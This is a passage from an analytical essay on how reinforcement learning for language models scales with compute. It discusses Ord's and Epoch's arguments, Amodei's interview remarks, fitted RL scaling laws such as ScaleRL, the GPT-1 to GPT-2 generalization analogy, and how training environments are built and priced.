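But Epoch doubts Ord's figure of 10,000. Ord read the slopes from a few points on a chart whose axis had no numbers, and such slopes often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Epoch also expects newer methods to have improved the slope, because RL was such a small part of the budget when OpenAI trained o1 and o3 that there was little reason to make it efficient. Epoch cites the ScaleRL study, in which a newer training recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable tests, although at much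 smaller scale. Nobody outside the companies knows whether OpenAI has doubled its slope in the same way, but if it has, RL would add about as many points per tenfold increase in compute as inference does, and Ord's 10,000 would fall to about 100.

Epoch also objects that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced maths. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months. Epoch estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly five to ten a year, as chips get cheaper and developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones. At the fast end of that range, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost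 $500 two years later. Epoch adds that the trend may look faster than it is, because these smaller models tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

The point about price answers only part of Ord's argument. It shows that today's abilities will soon cost less, but it does not make the next tenfold increase in RL cheaper, and whoever wants the newest abilities still has to pay the newest price. Epoch's remark seems more damaging to Ord: RL can teach a model tasks that it could not solve before with *any* amount of inference. Extra tokens cannot substitute for RL on such tasks, so an exchange rate calculated from AIME undervalues RL.

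### Amodei on "log returns"

Amodei himself relied on diminishing returns later in the interview. He had described a hypothetical AI company that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half on training and half on serving customers. Patel asked why such a company would not put more than half into training if progress was so fast. "Remember the log returns to scale," Amodei replied. Raising the share from 50% to 70% would cost another $20 billion and give the company only 1.4 times as much training compute. It might do better to spend the money on inference or hiring good engineers.

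At the slope shown in OpenAI's chart, training with 1.4 times as much compute adds about two points on AIME. Amodei was talking about training in general, but the example shows how little a company gains by stretching its budget. When Patel pressed him, Amodei added that he meant returns diminish once a company is already spending $50 billion a year. Patel thought even a diminished return could be worth a lot if it produced a genius-level model.

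Amodei and Ord largely agree on the arithmetic. They differ over how long compute can keep multiplying and how much each multiplication improves scores. Three years of threefold growth would give a company 27 times as much compute, or about 1.4 tenfold increases. On OpenAI's slope, that would add about 22 points, less than the rise on the o1 chart. Amodei expects that to be enough because he thinks models are already close to the level of human experts. He also accepts that spending on compute must eventually level off, because the economy might grow by 10–20% a year with AI, he told Patel, but not by 300%. After that, log-linear returns would mean slow progress unless researchers kept finding better methods.

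### The pace of progress in 2026

If RL had been the main source of progress and was no longer cheap, one might expect models to have improved more slowly in 2026, and several people did expect this. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, argued that RL had given companies about two years of extra progress "for free", and gave a slowdown in 2026–27 as the best guess.

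Progress has not slowed so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, which was above that trend. The previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was five points lower.

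Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures of progress since 2023 and found strong signs of acceleration in three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models. This is good evidence against a general plateau, but it doesn't show what RL contributed, because developers introduced heavier RL, more inference compute and other changes within the same few months.

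The most detailed look inside a company came from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. Most of the tasks behind these scores have clear answers.

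METR guessed that AI help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. RL could still be taking a growing share of Anthropic's compute while the total stays on trend. Readers cannot check whether it is. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

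The blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers with that. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the same benefit from large-scale RL a year later. If so, Amodei's view of RL looks better than METR's analysis alone would suggest. METR itself thought that factors other than AI help had probably contributed in late 2025, so both accounts may be partly right.

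Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. That does not contradict Ord, because each tenfold increase in RL could be getting harder to afford while researchers, with help from AI, found better methods quickly enough to compensate. Scores would then keep rising, but compute would explain less of the improvement than Amodei's hypothesis implies.

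*Over eight months of progress in two* examines the unusually large improvement in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. It cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new and bigger class, and speculates that Anthropic used about 10²⁷ operations to train it. If so, some of the improvement could have come from pre-training, and the pace of improvement might fall back once the size of new models returned to trend.

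In October 2026, Google DeepMind said it saw no significant acceleration in its internal index of ability, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and more investment in the organization. But in an interview the next month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the laboratory, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in recent gains. Even the October explanation doesn't show how much RL contributed, because "more compute" covers both pre-training and RL.

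### What companies have disclosed about RL spending

To calculate the return on RL, outsiders would need to know how much of it went into each model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published such figures in 2026. Analysts have described the trend without giving amounts. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported that companies generally spent little on RL compared with pre-training. In January 2026, the same firm's *RL Environments and RL for Science* (AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026) reported that major gains were coming from the rapid growth of RL compute, and that the laboratories were "laser focused" on increasing it.

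The clearest disclosure comes from Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Digital Applied reported in February 2026 that Cursor had built Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20 times further on the same pre-trained model it had used for Composer 1. Post-training used more compute than the original pre-training had. Cursor evidently still found more RL worthwhile beyond the point where Ord expected it to stop being so. Because both versions share the same pre-trained model, comparing them is also one of the better natural experiments on RL. However, Composer 1.5 adjusts how long it reasons to the difficulty of the task, so inference affects its results as well.

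Cursor's position also differs from Anthropic's, because Cursor didn't pay for the original pre-training of its later models. Composer 2 and 2.5 start from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot trained and released for anyone to use, and Cursor added only some further pre-training on code. A tenfold increase in RL therefore multiplies most of Cursor's training bill by ten from the beginning, so it never had the long period of nearly free gains that OpenAI had.

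Cursor needed harder tasks as well as more compute. During RL, Composer 2.5 began to solve most of its training problems, which left it with little to learn from them. According to *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor selected and created harder tasks as training went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one kind, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. A chart with only compute on its axis doesn't show the effort that went into these tasks.

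Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute, so it has not concluded that RL alone is enough. One reason may be that RL works better on a better base model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering the pre-training loss improved the model's performance after RL. The gain of 15 or 16 points per tenfold increase in compute on OpenAI's charts therefore applies to the models OpenAI had in 2024 and 2025, and the same amount of RL could improve a different model more or less.

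## Fitted scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Patel was wrong, strictly speaking, to say that there was "no publicly known scaling law" for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), published four months before the interview, fitted a curve to the early part of several RL runs and used it to forecast the rest. Such laws for programs that play board games go back to 2021. But Patel had a point about the models that companies sell, which were the ones he was asking about. Khatri and colleagues used fairly small models and mostly one kind of task, and OpenAI had published charts for its much larger models but no formula.

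### The ScaleRL experiment

Khatri and colleagues did most of this work at Meta, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). They studied which ways of running RL keep working as compute grows and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion weights and a public set of about 53,000 maths problems. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program checked the answers.

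The researchers held 1,000 randomly chosen problems out of training. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of these problems 16 times, and the researchers recorded the share of correct attempts. The score therefore measures performance on new problems of a familiar kind. In this experiment, more compute meant more passes through the remaining 52,000 problems.

The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, the same number DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, although on newer chips. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores from the first half of the run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores rise too irregularly. Then they continued the run, and the later scores were close to the forecast. They did the same with a larger model, Llama-4 Scout, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a 45,000 GPU-hour run.

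Their curve has this formula:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

*R*(*C*) is the score after an amount *C* of RL compute, and *R*<sub>0</sub> is the score before RL starts. *A* is the ceiling (not the *A* in the pre-training law). *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

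Suppose a model starts at 0.20 and has a ceiling of 0.60, with *B* = 1 and *C*<sub>mid</sub> = 10,000 GPU-hours. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. At 10,000 hours the fraction is 0.40 ÷ 2, so the score is 0.40. The other scores follow in the same way:

| GPU-hours | Score | Gain from ten times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.204 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.236 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 16.4 points |
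| 100,000 | 0.564 | 16.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.596 | 3.2 points |

Someone who tested this model only at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours would see a perfectly straight line on a logarithmic axis. Extending the line would forecast a score of 0.73 at a million hours, but the true score would be 0.60. The line would pass the ceiling before 170,000 hours. Its slope happens to be almost the same as on OpenAI's o1 chart, which also covered a hundredfold range. A straight line over that range is compatible with a ceiling just beyond its end.

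### How quickly a run uses up its gains

The fitted values for the real runs show how much the ceiling depends on the set-up:

| Run | *C*<sub>mid</sub> (GPU-hours) | *B* | Ceiling *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Same model, longer attempts | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Same model, more attempts per update (the 100,000-hour run) | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
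| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |
| 8-billion model trained on maths and code: maths score | 2,896 | 2.05 | 0.595 |
| 8-billion model trained on maths and code: code score | 1,675 | 1.09 | 0.615 |

When the researchers repeated the standard run three times, the ceiling varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Adding code therefore made no clear difference to the maths ceiling. Maths and code scores both rose along smooth curves in the same run, which modestly supports Amodei's claim that scaling holds on a "wide variety" of tasks, but the run covered only two kinds.

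The table's values for the 100,000-hour run also imply that the model had made 93% of its possible gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end, so the second 50,000 hours could not have added more than about three points. The forecast was right that the curve would flatten and roughly where, which is useful to know before spending the money, but it did not predict large further gains.

In that run, getting from 10% to 90% of the possible gain took about 13 times more compute. OpenAI's line for o1 and o3 stayed roughly straight over a 10,000-fold range of compute. A single curve running from 0 to 100% would match that line only if *B* were about 0.33, a fifth of the value Khatri and colleagues found. OpenAI's training may have behaved that way. It seems at least as likely that the company kept changing the tasks and the model, so that its line joins several shorter curves, each of which would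 have flattened by itself. If so, the line reflects the return on those changes as well as the return on compute.

### What raises a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with recipes based on those of DeepSeek, Qwen, Magistral and MiniMax, and fitted a different ceiling to each. ScaleRL's was the highest, at 0.61. Some methods that were ahead early in training finished behind, so someone who compares only current scores in a short trial can pick the wrong one.

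One of the largest improvements came from reducing rounding errors. Some of the chips produce the model's attempts and others update its weights. The two groups run different software, and they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Each update depends on the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors distort what the model learns. When the researchers had both groups calculate the model's last layer with more precise 32-bit numbers, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. According to the fit, the less precise version would not have reached 0.61 with any amount of compute.

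This fits Amodei's hypothesis well, because numerical stability is one of his seven factors. But the researchers also replaced the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the weights, and two newer formulas had much higher ceilings than the older one, DAPO. That kind of evidence would count against his view that cleverness matters little.

The evidence became weaker when Khatri and colleagues tested the finished recipe. They undid one choice at a time and trained again for 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version reached about the same ceiling, including those with DAPO and with less precise numbers, and the choices mainly affected how fast the model got there. Apparently several of the improvements protect against the same instabilities, so a recipe can lose any one of them if it has the rest. The researchers kept the precision fix anyway, partly because Scout did better with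 it. Finding a stable recipe still took some ingenuity, but Amodei's "doesn't matter very much" is a fair description as long as one compares good recipes with each other and not with bad ones.

Model size made a clearer difference. In the standard run, Scout's ceiling was ten points above the smaller model's, and Scout overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. More pre-training seems to help as well, even at a fixed size. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes puzzle experiments with small models whose pre-training compute varied a thousandfold. Among models of the same size, those with more pre-training still scored higher after fine-tuning on worked solutions, the stage before RL. Cursor's engineers saw something similar in a commercial model. An RL curve therefore describes only one starting model, and a company that hits a ceiling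 can try again from a better one.

### Why the middle looks straight

The log-linear law that Amodei cited is an approximation to the middle of the S-shaped curve. Let *q* be the share of the possible gain that the model has made so far. The slope of the curve against the natural logarithm of compute is then

$$\frac{dR}{d\ln C} = (A - R_0)\,B\,q(1-q)$$

The product *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.25 when the model is halfway to its ceiling and 0.21 when it has made 30% or 70% of the gain. Over that stretch the slope hardly changes, so a straight line fits well:

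$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \ln(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *B*<sub>lin</sub> is the slope and *C*<sub>ref</sub> is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. Near the ceiling, *q*(1 − *q*) falls towards zero and the line is no longer useful.

The divisor problem described earlier gives some intuition for this shape. A model learns most from problems it solves about half the time, because its attempts at them rarely all earn the same reward.

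Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, derive both laws from a simple model of training. In it, a language model picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out, and RL makes strategies that work more likely. They prove that both laws approximate the resulting scores over a limited range, with an error that grows at most with the square of the range. The proof assumes a single training problem and a language model that is no longer getting better at carrying out its strategies. It helps explain why such simple curves fit, but it gives no reason to expect a straight line to continue.

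They cite Meta's announcement of Muse Spark, among other sources, for the log-linear form. Meta described its RL gains there as "smooth, predictable", but published no equation and no forecast made in advance. It was more rigorous about pre-training in the same announcement, where it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and used it to compare the new method with the old. The announcement is therefore good evidence for the shape of the RL curve, but does little to show that anyone could have predicted it.

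Meta plotted its scores against training steps, not compute, but this may matter little. In their own runs, Cheng and colleagues found that the logarithm of GPU-hours rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of steps, so a line that was straight when plotted against one was nearly straight against the other. The same may well be true of Meta's runs, although Meta's penalty on long reasoning makes this less certain.

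### How far ahead the forecasts work

Cheng and colleagues also tested the two laws. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights, on 48,000 maths problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Unlike Khatri and colleagues, they measured scores on five separate tests, three in maths, one in coding and one in planning.

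Both laws fitted the first 200 steps about equally well, but neither was always better after that. The scores of the copy trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while those of the copy trained on maths and code began to level off, so the line increasingly overestimated them. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute for maths and for the average of all five tests, but were less reliable for coding and planning.

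Amodei estimates that the industry's compute triples each year. At that rate it doubles in under eight months, so a projection to twice the compute falls short of his forecast, which reaches at least a year or two ahead.

The slopes also varied more than one would like in a law. On the 2024 AIME, the copy trained only on maths gained about 13 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the copy also trained on coding gained about 22. OpenAI's charts show a gain of 15 or 16 points. Adding a few thousand coding problems coincided with much faster progress on a maths exam, and Amodei could reasonably take some encouragement from that. But there was only one run of each kind, and the slopes cover only the first 200 steps.

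The ceilings were even less certain. For the copy trained on both subjects, the same coding-test scores gave a fitted ceiling of 0.49 with compute measured in GPU-hours and 0.38 with compute measured in steps. For the other copy, the fit put the coding ceiling at 100%, with a midpoint of more than a million GPU-hours. Those values only reflect that the run ended long before the curve bent. Cheng and colleagues warn against reading such numbers as long-run limits.

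On the 2024 AIME, the fitted ceilings were 36% for RL training on maths and 47% for RL training on maths and code. The same base model scored 63% when trained instead to imitate solutions written by a larger model, so it was evidently able to do much better than either ceiling. The ceilings applied only to those RL runs, with those problems and settings.

### Dividing the compute

Pre-training laws helped companies partly by showing how to spend a budget. The best-known rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is that the model and its training text should grow at the same pace. Two studies published since the interview look for similar rules in RL, one for language models and one for game-playing programs.

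Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook* (a different Cheng), studied language models with 4 to 8 billion weights on maths problems, using about 120,000 GPU-hours. They did not ask how large the model should be. They took a given model and a fixed number of attempts, and divided the attempts like this:

$$\text{total attempts} = \text{problems per update} \times \text{attempts per problem} \times \text{updates}$$

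With 32 problems per update, a budget of 512,000 attempts allows 1,000 updates at 16 attempts per problem or 125 updates at 128 attempts per problem.

They found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget, then levels off. On fairly easy problems, which the model could already solve 30–60% of the time, it rose to 512, and 2,048 attempts brought no further improvement. On hard problems it levelled off at a lower number, because the model wastes many attempts on problems it never solves. The number of problems per update mattered much less, as long as it was large enough to keep training stable.

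The number of problems mattered too. With 6,000 problems to practise on, the model still benefited from 512 attempts at each. With only 500, 256 attempts each worked best, and at 512 the model began to overfit, so its scores on new problems fell. More compute could not make up for the shortage of problems, which agrees with Amodei's view that compute and data have to grow together.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) measured how the best model size changes with compute. They trained agents at Google DeepMind on two games, Starpilot and Craftax, with no pre-training or language. With ten times as much compute, the best choice was a model about 2.7 times as large that saw about 3.7 times as much of the game. This is surprisingly close to the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues, which would multiply both model size and data by 3.2.

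The researchers tested their rule with ten times the compute they had used to fit it. In Craftax, it gave almost exactly the best size. In Starpilot, the size it gave was 31% too large, but this hardly affected how well the agent played.

They had less success predicting raw game scores, so they turned to Elo, the rating system used in chess. They compared every pair of agents on the same set of levels and counted the higher score as a win. Elo ratings rose log-linearly, by 224 to 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute. An agent with ten times the compute of another would thus beat it about 80% of the time. At a hundred times the compute used in the fit, the forecast was about 80 points too high in both games, so an agent with the forecast rating would have beaten the real one 61% of the time. That is a respectable result for such a large extrapolation, and no language-model study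 discussed here has tested an RL forecast nearly as far ahead.

Elo may work better partly because it has no maximum, whereas a score out of 100 has to flatten eventually. But an Elo rating measures only how strong a player is relative to other players, so a company can't use an Elo forecast to tell when a model will be able to do an accountant's job.

In both studies, learning one thing sometimes got in the way of another. In the *IsoCompute Playbook* experiments, some of the easy problems ended with success rates near zero, even though the model had solved each at least 30% of the time before training. More attempts per problem made progress more even. In Craftax, agents learned to fight enemies, then mostly stopped once they learned to enter a dungeon, which earned more reward. During this switch, a smaller model did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that there may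 be no single scaling law for every RL environment. Amodei's plan is to train one model on many environments, so this kind of interference could become more important, although larger models may have more room for different skills.

### "The same scaling"

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic was seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". In one respect this is more accurate than it sounds. Far above *C*<sub>mid</sub>, the S-shaped curve turns into

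$$R(C) \approx A - \frac{D}{C^B}, \qquad D = (A - R_0)\,C_{\text{mid}}^{\,B}$$

This has the same form as the pre-training law, in which the distance to a fixed limit shrinks as a power of compute.

The exponents are very different, however. In the pre-training example near the start, with an exponent of 0.05, ten times more compute removed 11% of the avoidable loss. With the exponent of 1.70 from the longest ScaleRL run, ten times more compute removes 98% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. RL on a fixed set of problems therefore improves quickly and soon levels off, whereas pre-training keeps improving slowly for a very long time.

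The evidence also covers a much shorter range of compute. The longest ScaleRL fit and its test together span less than a 70-fold range, while pre-training laws span many orders of magnitude. Over such a short range, the predicted ceiling depends heavily on the choice of formula. When Khatri and colleagues fitted the usual pre-training formula to the first half of the same run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, or 0.74 when they left out more of the early scores. The run levelled off near 0.65, as the S-shaped curve had indicated in both cases.

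A more basic difference is that researchers fit a pre-training law to results from many separately trained models, but fit a ScaleRL curve to points from a single run. A company can use a pre-training law to estimate the loss of a model it has not started to train, while a ScaleRL curve forecasts the rest of the run it was fitted to. Khatri and colleagues list a law that covers pre-training compute, model size and the amount of RL data as future work. Without one, a company has to begin a new run before it can fit a curve to it.

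The contrast is partly unfair to RL, though, because pre-training laws predict loss and are much worse at predicting test scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that models with similar pre-training compute can differ widely in reasoning or in following instructions once their developers finish training them. Pre-training laws would look less impressive too if researchers had judged them by test scores.

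Khatri and colleagues tested their model on held-back problems from the same source as its training problems. This weakness isn't specific to RL, since pre-training researchers also measure loss on held-back text. But text from the whole web covers a large part of what people write about, whereas the held-back problems in ScaleRL covered only maths. Even within maths, gains on these problems may not carry over to other tests. In runs with fewer attempts per update, scores on the held-back problems continued to improve after scores on outside tests had stalled.

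Anthropic may have much better curves than these. Amodei did not say how much compute Anthropic's curves cover, whether anyone used them to make forecasts, or whether the company added new tasks along the way. The last point matters most for his argument because he expects companies to keep widening the range of tasks. A ceiling on 52,000 maths problems is not a great obstacle to that argument if new tasks keep raising it. None of the published laws describes how much a ceiling rises as a developer adds new kinds of task.

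## Why Amodei expects varied training tasks to produce general skill

When a developer adds a new kind of task to RL training, the model usually gets better at that task. Amodei thinks a model trained on enough kinds of task will also improve at tasks it has never practised, because he saw a similar change in language models between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

### The analogy

Early language models learned from narrow collections of text. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 learned from "a bunch of fanfiction, I think actually", when datasets held roughly a billion words. Getting better at predicting such text did not make a model much better at other things. He said models started to generalize only when OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages from all over the web.

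Amodei thinks RL is repeating the stages of pretraining as it moves from maths contests to code and many other tasks. The maths contests correspond to the fiction GPT-1 was trained on, so on his view it is unsurprising if RL on maths alone leaves a model weak at other tasks. Generalization should increase as the range of tasks widens.

He also gave an example of the generalization he saw at the time. When he gave a model a list of houses with their sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern as if it were doing linear regression, which means fitting a straight line to data. Suppose the list has a house of 1,000 square feet at $210,000, one of 1,500 at $290,000 and one of 2,000 at $410,000. The best-fitting line rises by $200 per square foot and predicts a price of about $503,000 for a house of 2,500 square feet. The model had never seen the list before, so it had to work out the relationship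 from the list itself. Amodei admitted that it did this "not great", and he gave no measurements. The example shows what he hopes RL will produce, which is a model that can handle a new program after practising with many others.

### What the GPT papers show

Amodei was almost correct in remembering GPT-1's training text as fanfiction. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained the model on BooksCorpus, which they described in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* as more than 7,000 unpublished books. Bandy and Vincent (2021) reported in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* that the books came from Smashwords, a self-publishing website. The files held about 985 million words, though many books appeared more than once. Over a quarter of the files were romances, and 600 were categorized as vampire stories. So GPT-1 learned mostly from amateur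 novels, which are about as narrow as fanfiction.

It is less clear that GPT-1 generalized poorly. After pre-training, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained it a little further on labelled examples for each test. The model then set records on 9 of 12 datasets, including questions from science exams and from school English exams. When they skipped the pre-training, the average score on a group of these tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9. Pre-training on novels had evidently given the model skills useful well outside fiction. It could also do some tasks without further training. To classify a film review, for instance, the researchers added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Amodei, however, was referring to how well the model predicted other kinds of text, which their paper does not report.

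The evidence for GPT-2 is better. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, which Amodei wrote with Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes WebText, a training set of just over 8 million documents taken from web pages linked on the forum Reddit. The researchers kept a page only if its link had earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that someone had found it worth reading. They tested GPT-2 on eight other collections of text without training it on any of them, and it beat the previous records on seven. Some of these collections came from Wikipedia, although the researchers had removed all Wikipedia pages from WebText.

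GPT-2 could also do a range of tasks, with very uneven results. It matched three of four older systems at answering questions about a passage, though those systems had trained on more than 127,000 examples. But it got only 4.1% of factual questions right, and its summaries of news articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random from each article. Amodei's phrase "started to get generalization" is a fair description of these results.

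Radford, Wu and colleagues had a plausible explanation for why training on broad text teaches a model to do tasks. People who write on the web often demonstrate tasks in passing. For example, someone quotes a French phrase and then gives the English, and a model trained only to predict text will predict such passages better if it learns to translate. The researchers had tried to remove non-English pages from the training data, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French. GPT-2 could still translate French into English, though badly.

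GPT-2 also had 13 times as many weights as GPT-1, so breadth was not the only change. The researchers trained smaller models on WebText too, the smallest the same size as GPT-1, and comparing them gives some idea of how much size mattered. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words, so lower is better.

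| Test text | Previous record | Smallest WebText model (GPT-1's size) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last words of passages) | 99.8 | 35.1 | 8.6 |
| WikiText-2 | 39.1 | 29.4 | 18.3 |
| Penn Treebank | 46.5 | 65.9 | 35.8 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.5 | 17.5 |
| One Billion Word | 21.8 | 75.2 | 42.2 |

The smallest model beat the record on about three of the eight collections, and GPT-2 beat it on seven. Broad training text therefore accounts for part of GPT-2's success, and model size accounts for much of the rest. Neither paper reports a test of breadth alone, which would require training two models of the same size, one on BooksCorpus and one on WebText, and giving them the same tests.

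This is consistent with Amodei's hypothesis, since he lists compute and breadth separately. But the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 took more of both, which weakens a reading of the analogy in which developers only have to widen the range of tasks.

### Patel's objection

Patel found it confusing that companies seem to exist to teach models to use Slack, a workplace messaging program, or a particular API, an interface that lets one program control another. If a model needs a practice version of Slack to learn Slack, it may need another for every program an office uses. Paraphrasing Sutton's views, Patel similarly said that a system with the true core of human learning would not need a specially built environment to learn Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser.

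Amodei replied that he could speak only for Anthropic. Anthropic wants a lot of varied data because a model trained on it should generalize, he said, "not because we want to cover a specific document or a specific skill". The company is not trying to teach every possible skill, just as pre-training is not meant to show a model every way of putting words together.

Both men could be right about the same environment, because a copy of Slack can teach Slack and also add variety. Developers' purchases are some evidence of their priorities. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment companies for Epoch AI, found strong growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One founder said developers care a great deal about what is valuable and can be measured. A developer that wanted only variety would have less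 reason to concentrate on work that businesses pay for. But a researcher at one of the newer developers told Barber and Denain that tasks should draw on common skills, which is closer to Amodei's account.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that describes its training in unusual detail, seems to pursue both aims. Its employees report cases where its models fail, and it builds environments that reproduce those failures so that the next model can practise on them. This repairs particular weaknesses, much as Patel suspected. But the company also wrote in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it had used an ordinary training method, and that "essentially all" of the gains came from the scale, diversity and verifiability of the tasks and other training data. This agrees with Amodei's view that data matters more than clever methods. It supports his view of breadth less, because DeepSeek improved all three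 at once and did not publish how much diversity contributed.

### How developers build an environment

Barber and Denain describe some typical environments. One is a copy of Airbnb, in which the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Another is a copy of Excel, in which it has to turn raw data into a table of revenue by region. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores the result. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a programming environment often has only one, such as fixing a bug so that a set of tests passes.

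People write many of these tasks, but DeepSeek has automated much of the work. For the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), an AI agent built what the company calls general environments as follows:

1. The agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip. It collects relevant data from the web and stores it in a database.
2. It writes tools for using the data, for example a function that lists all the hotels in a city.
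3. It writes an easy task, a solution, and a program that checks solutions. The solution may use the tools but may not read the database directly.
4. If the solution fails the check, the agent corrects the solution or the checking program. Then it makes the task harder and repeats the process, adding tools if necessary.

One of the resulting tasks is to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The budget for the second day depends on the price of the hotel. If the room costs 800 yuan or more, for instance, lunch and dinner together must cost less than 350 yuan, and both restaurants must have a rating of at least 4.0. Finding a plan that meets every condition takes a long search, but a program can check a finished plan immediately.

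DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which removed tasks that were broken or far too hard. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a sample of 50 of them, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% at the first attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 62%.

DeepSeek built its programming environments from real problem reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, which it matched with the changes programmers had made in response. An AI agent then set up the software so that it would run. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the programmers' change made at least one failing test pass and made no passing test fail.

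The company also published the number of tasks it used to train the model as an agent:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Share of total | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | 59% | Real |
| Programming | 24,667 | 29% | Real |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% | Real |
| General | 4,417 | 5% | Built by an AI agent |

Only the general tasks, which span 1,827 environments, come close to the variety Amodei describes. They may matter out of proportion to their 5% share, because DeepSeek found that RL on them improved scores on three tool-use tests, while RL on search and code alone did not.

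DeepSeek has since begun training its models to write tasks, rewarding them when a task is both difficult and free of serious errors. For programming, one agent chooses a project and designs the task, and a second sets it up and removes any traces of the solution. Several more agents attempt it, and an inspector checks their attempts for mistakes and ways to cheat. If the inspector finds a problem, another agent repairs the task.

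### What environments cost

Information about prices comes mainly from the companies that sell environments. Kourabi and Patel of SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 such companies. They put the usual price of a website copy at about $20,000 and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT Agent. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good copy of a complicated product such as Slack. Single tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000, and an exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

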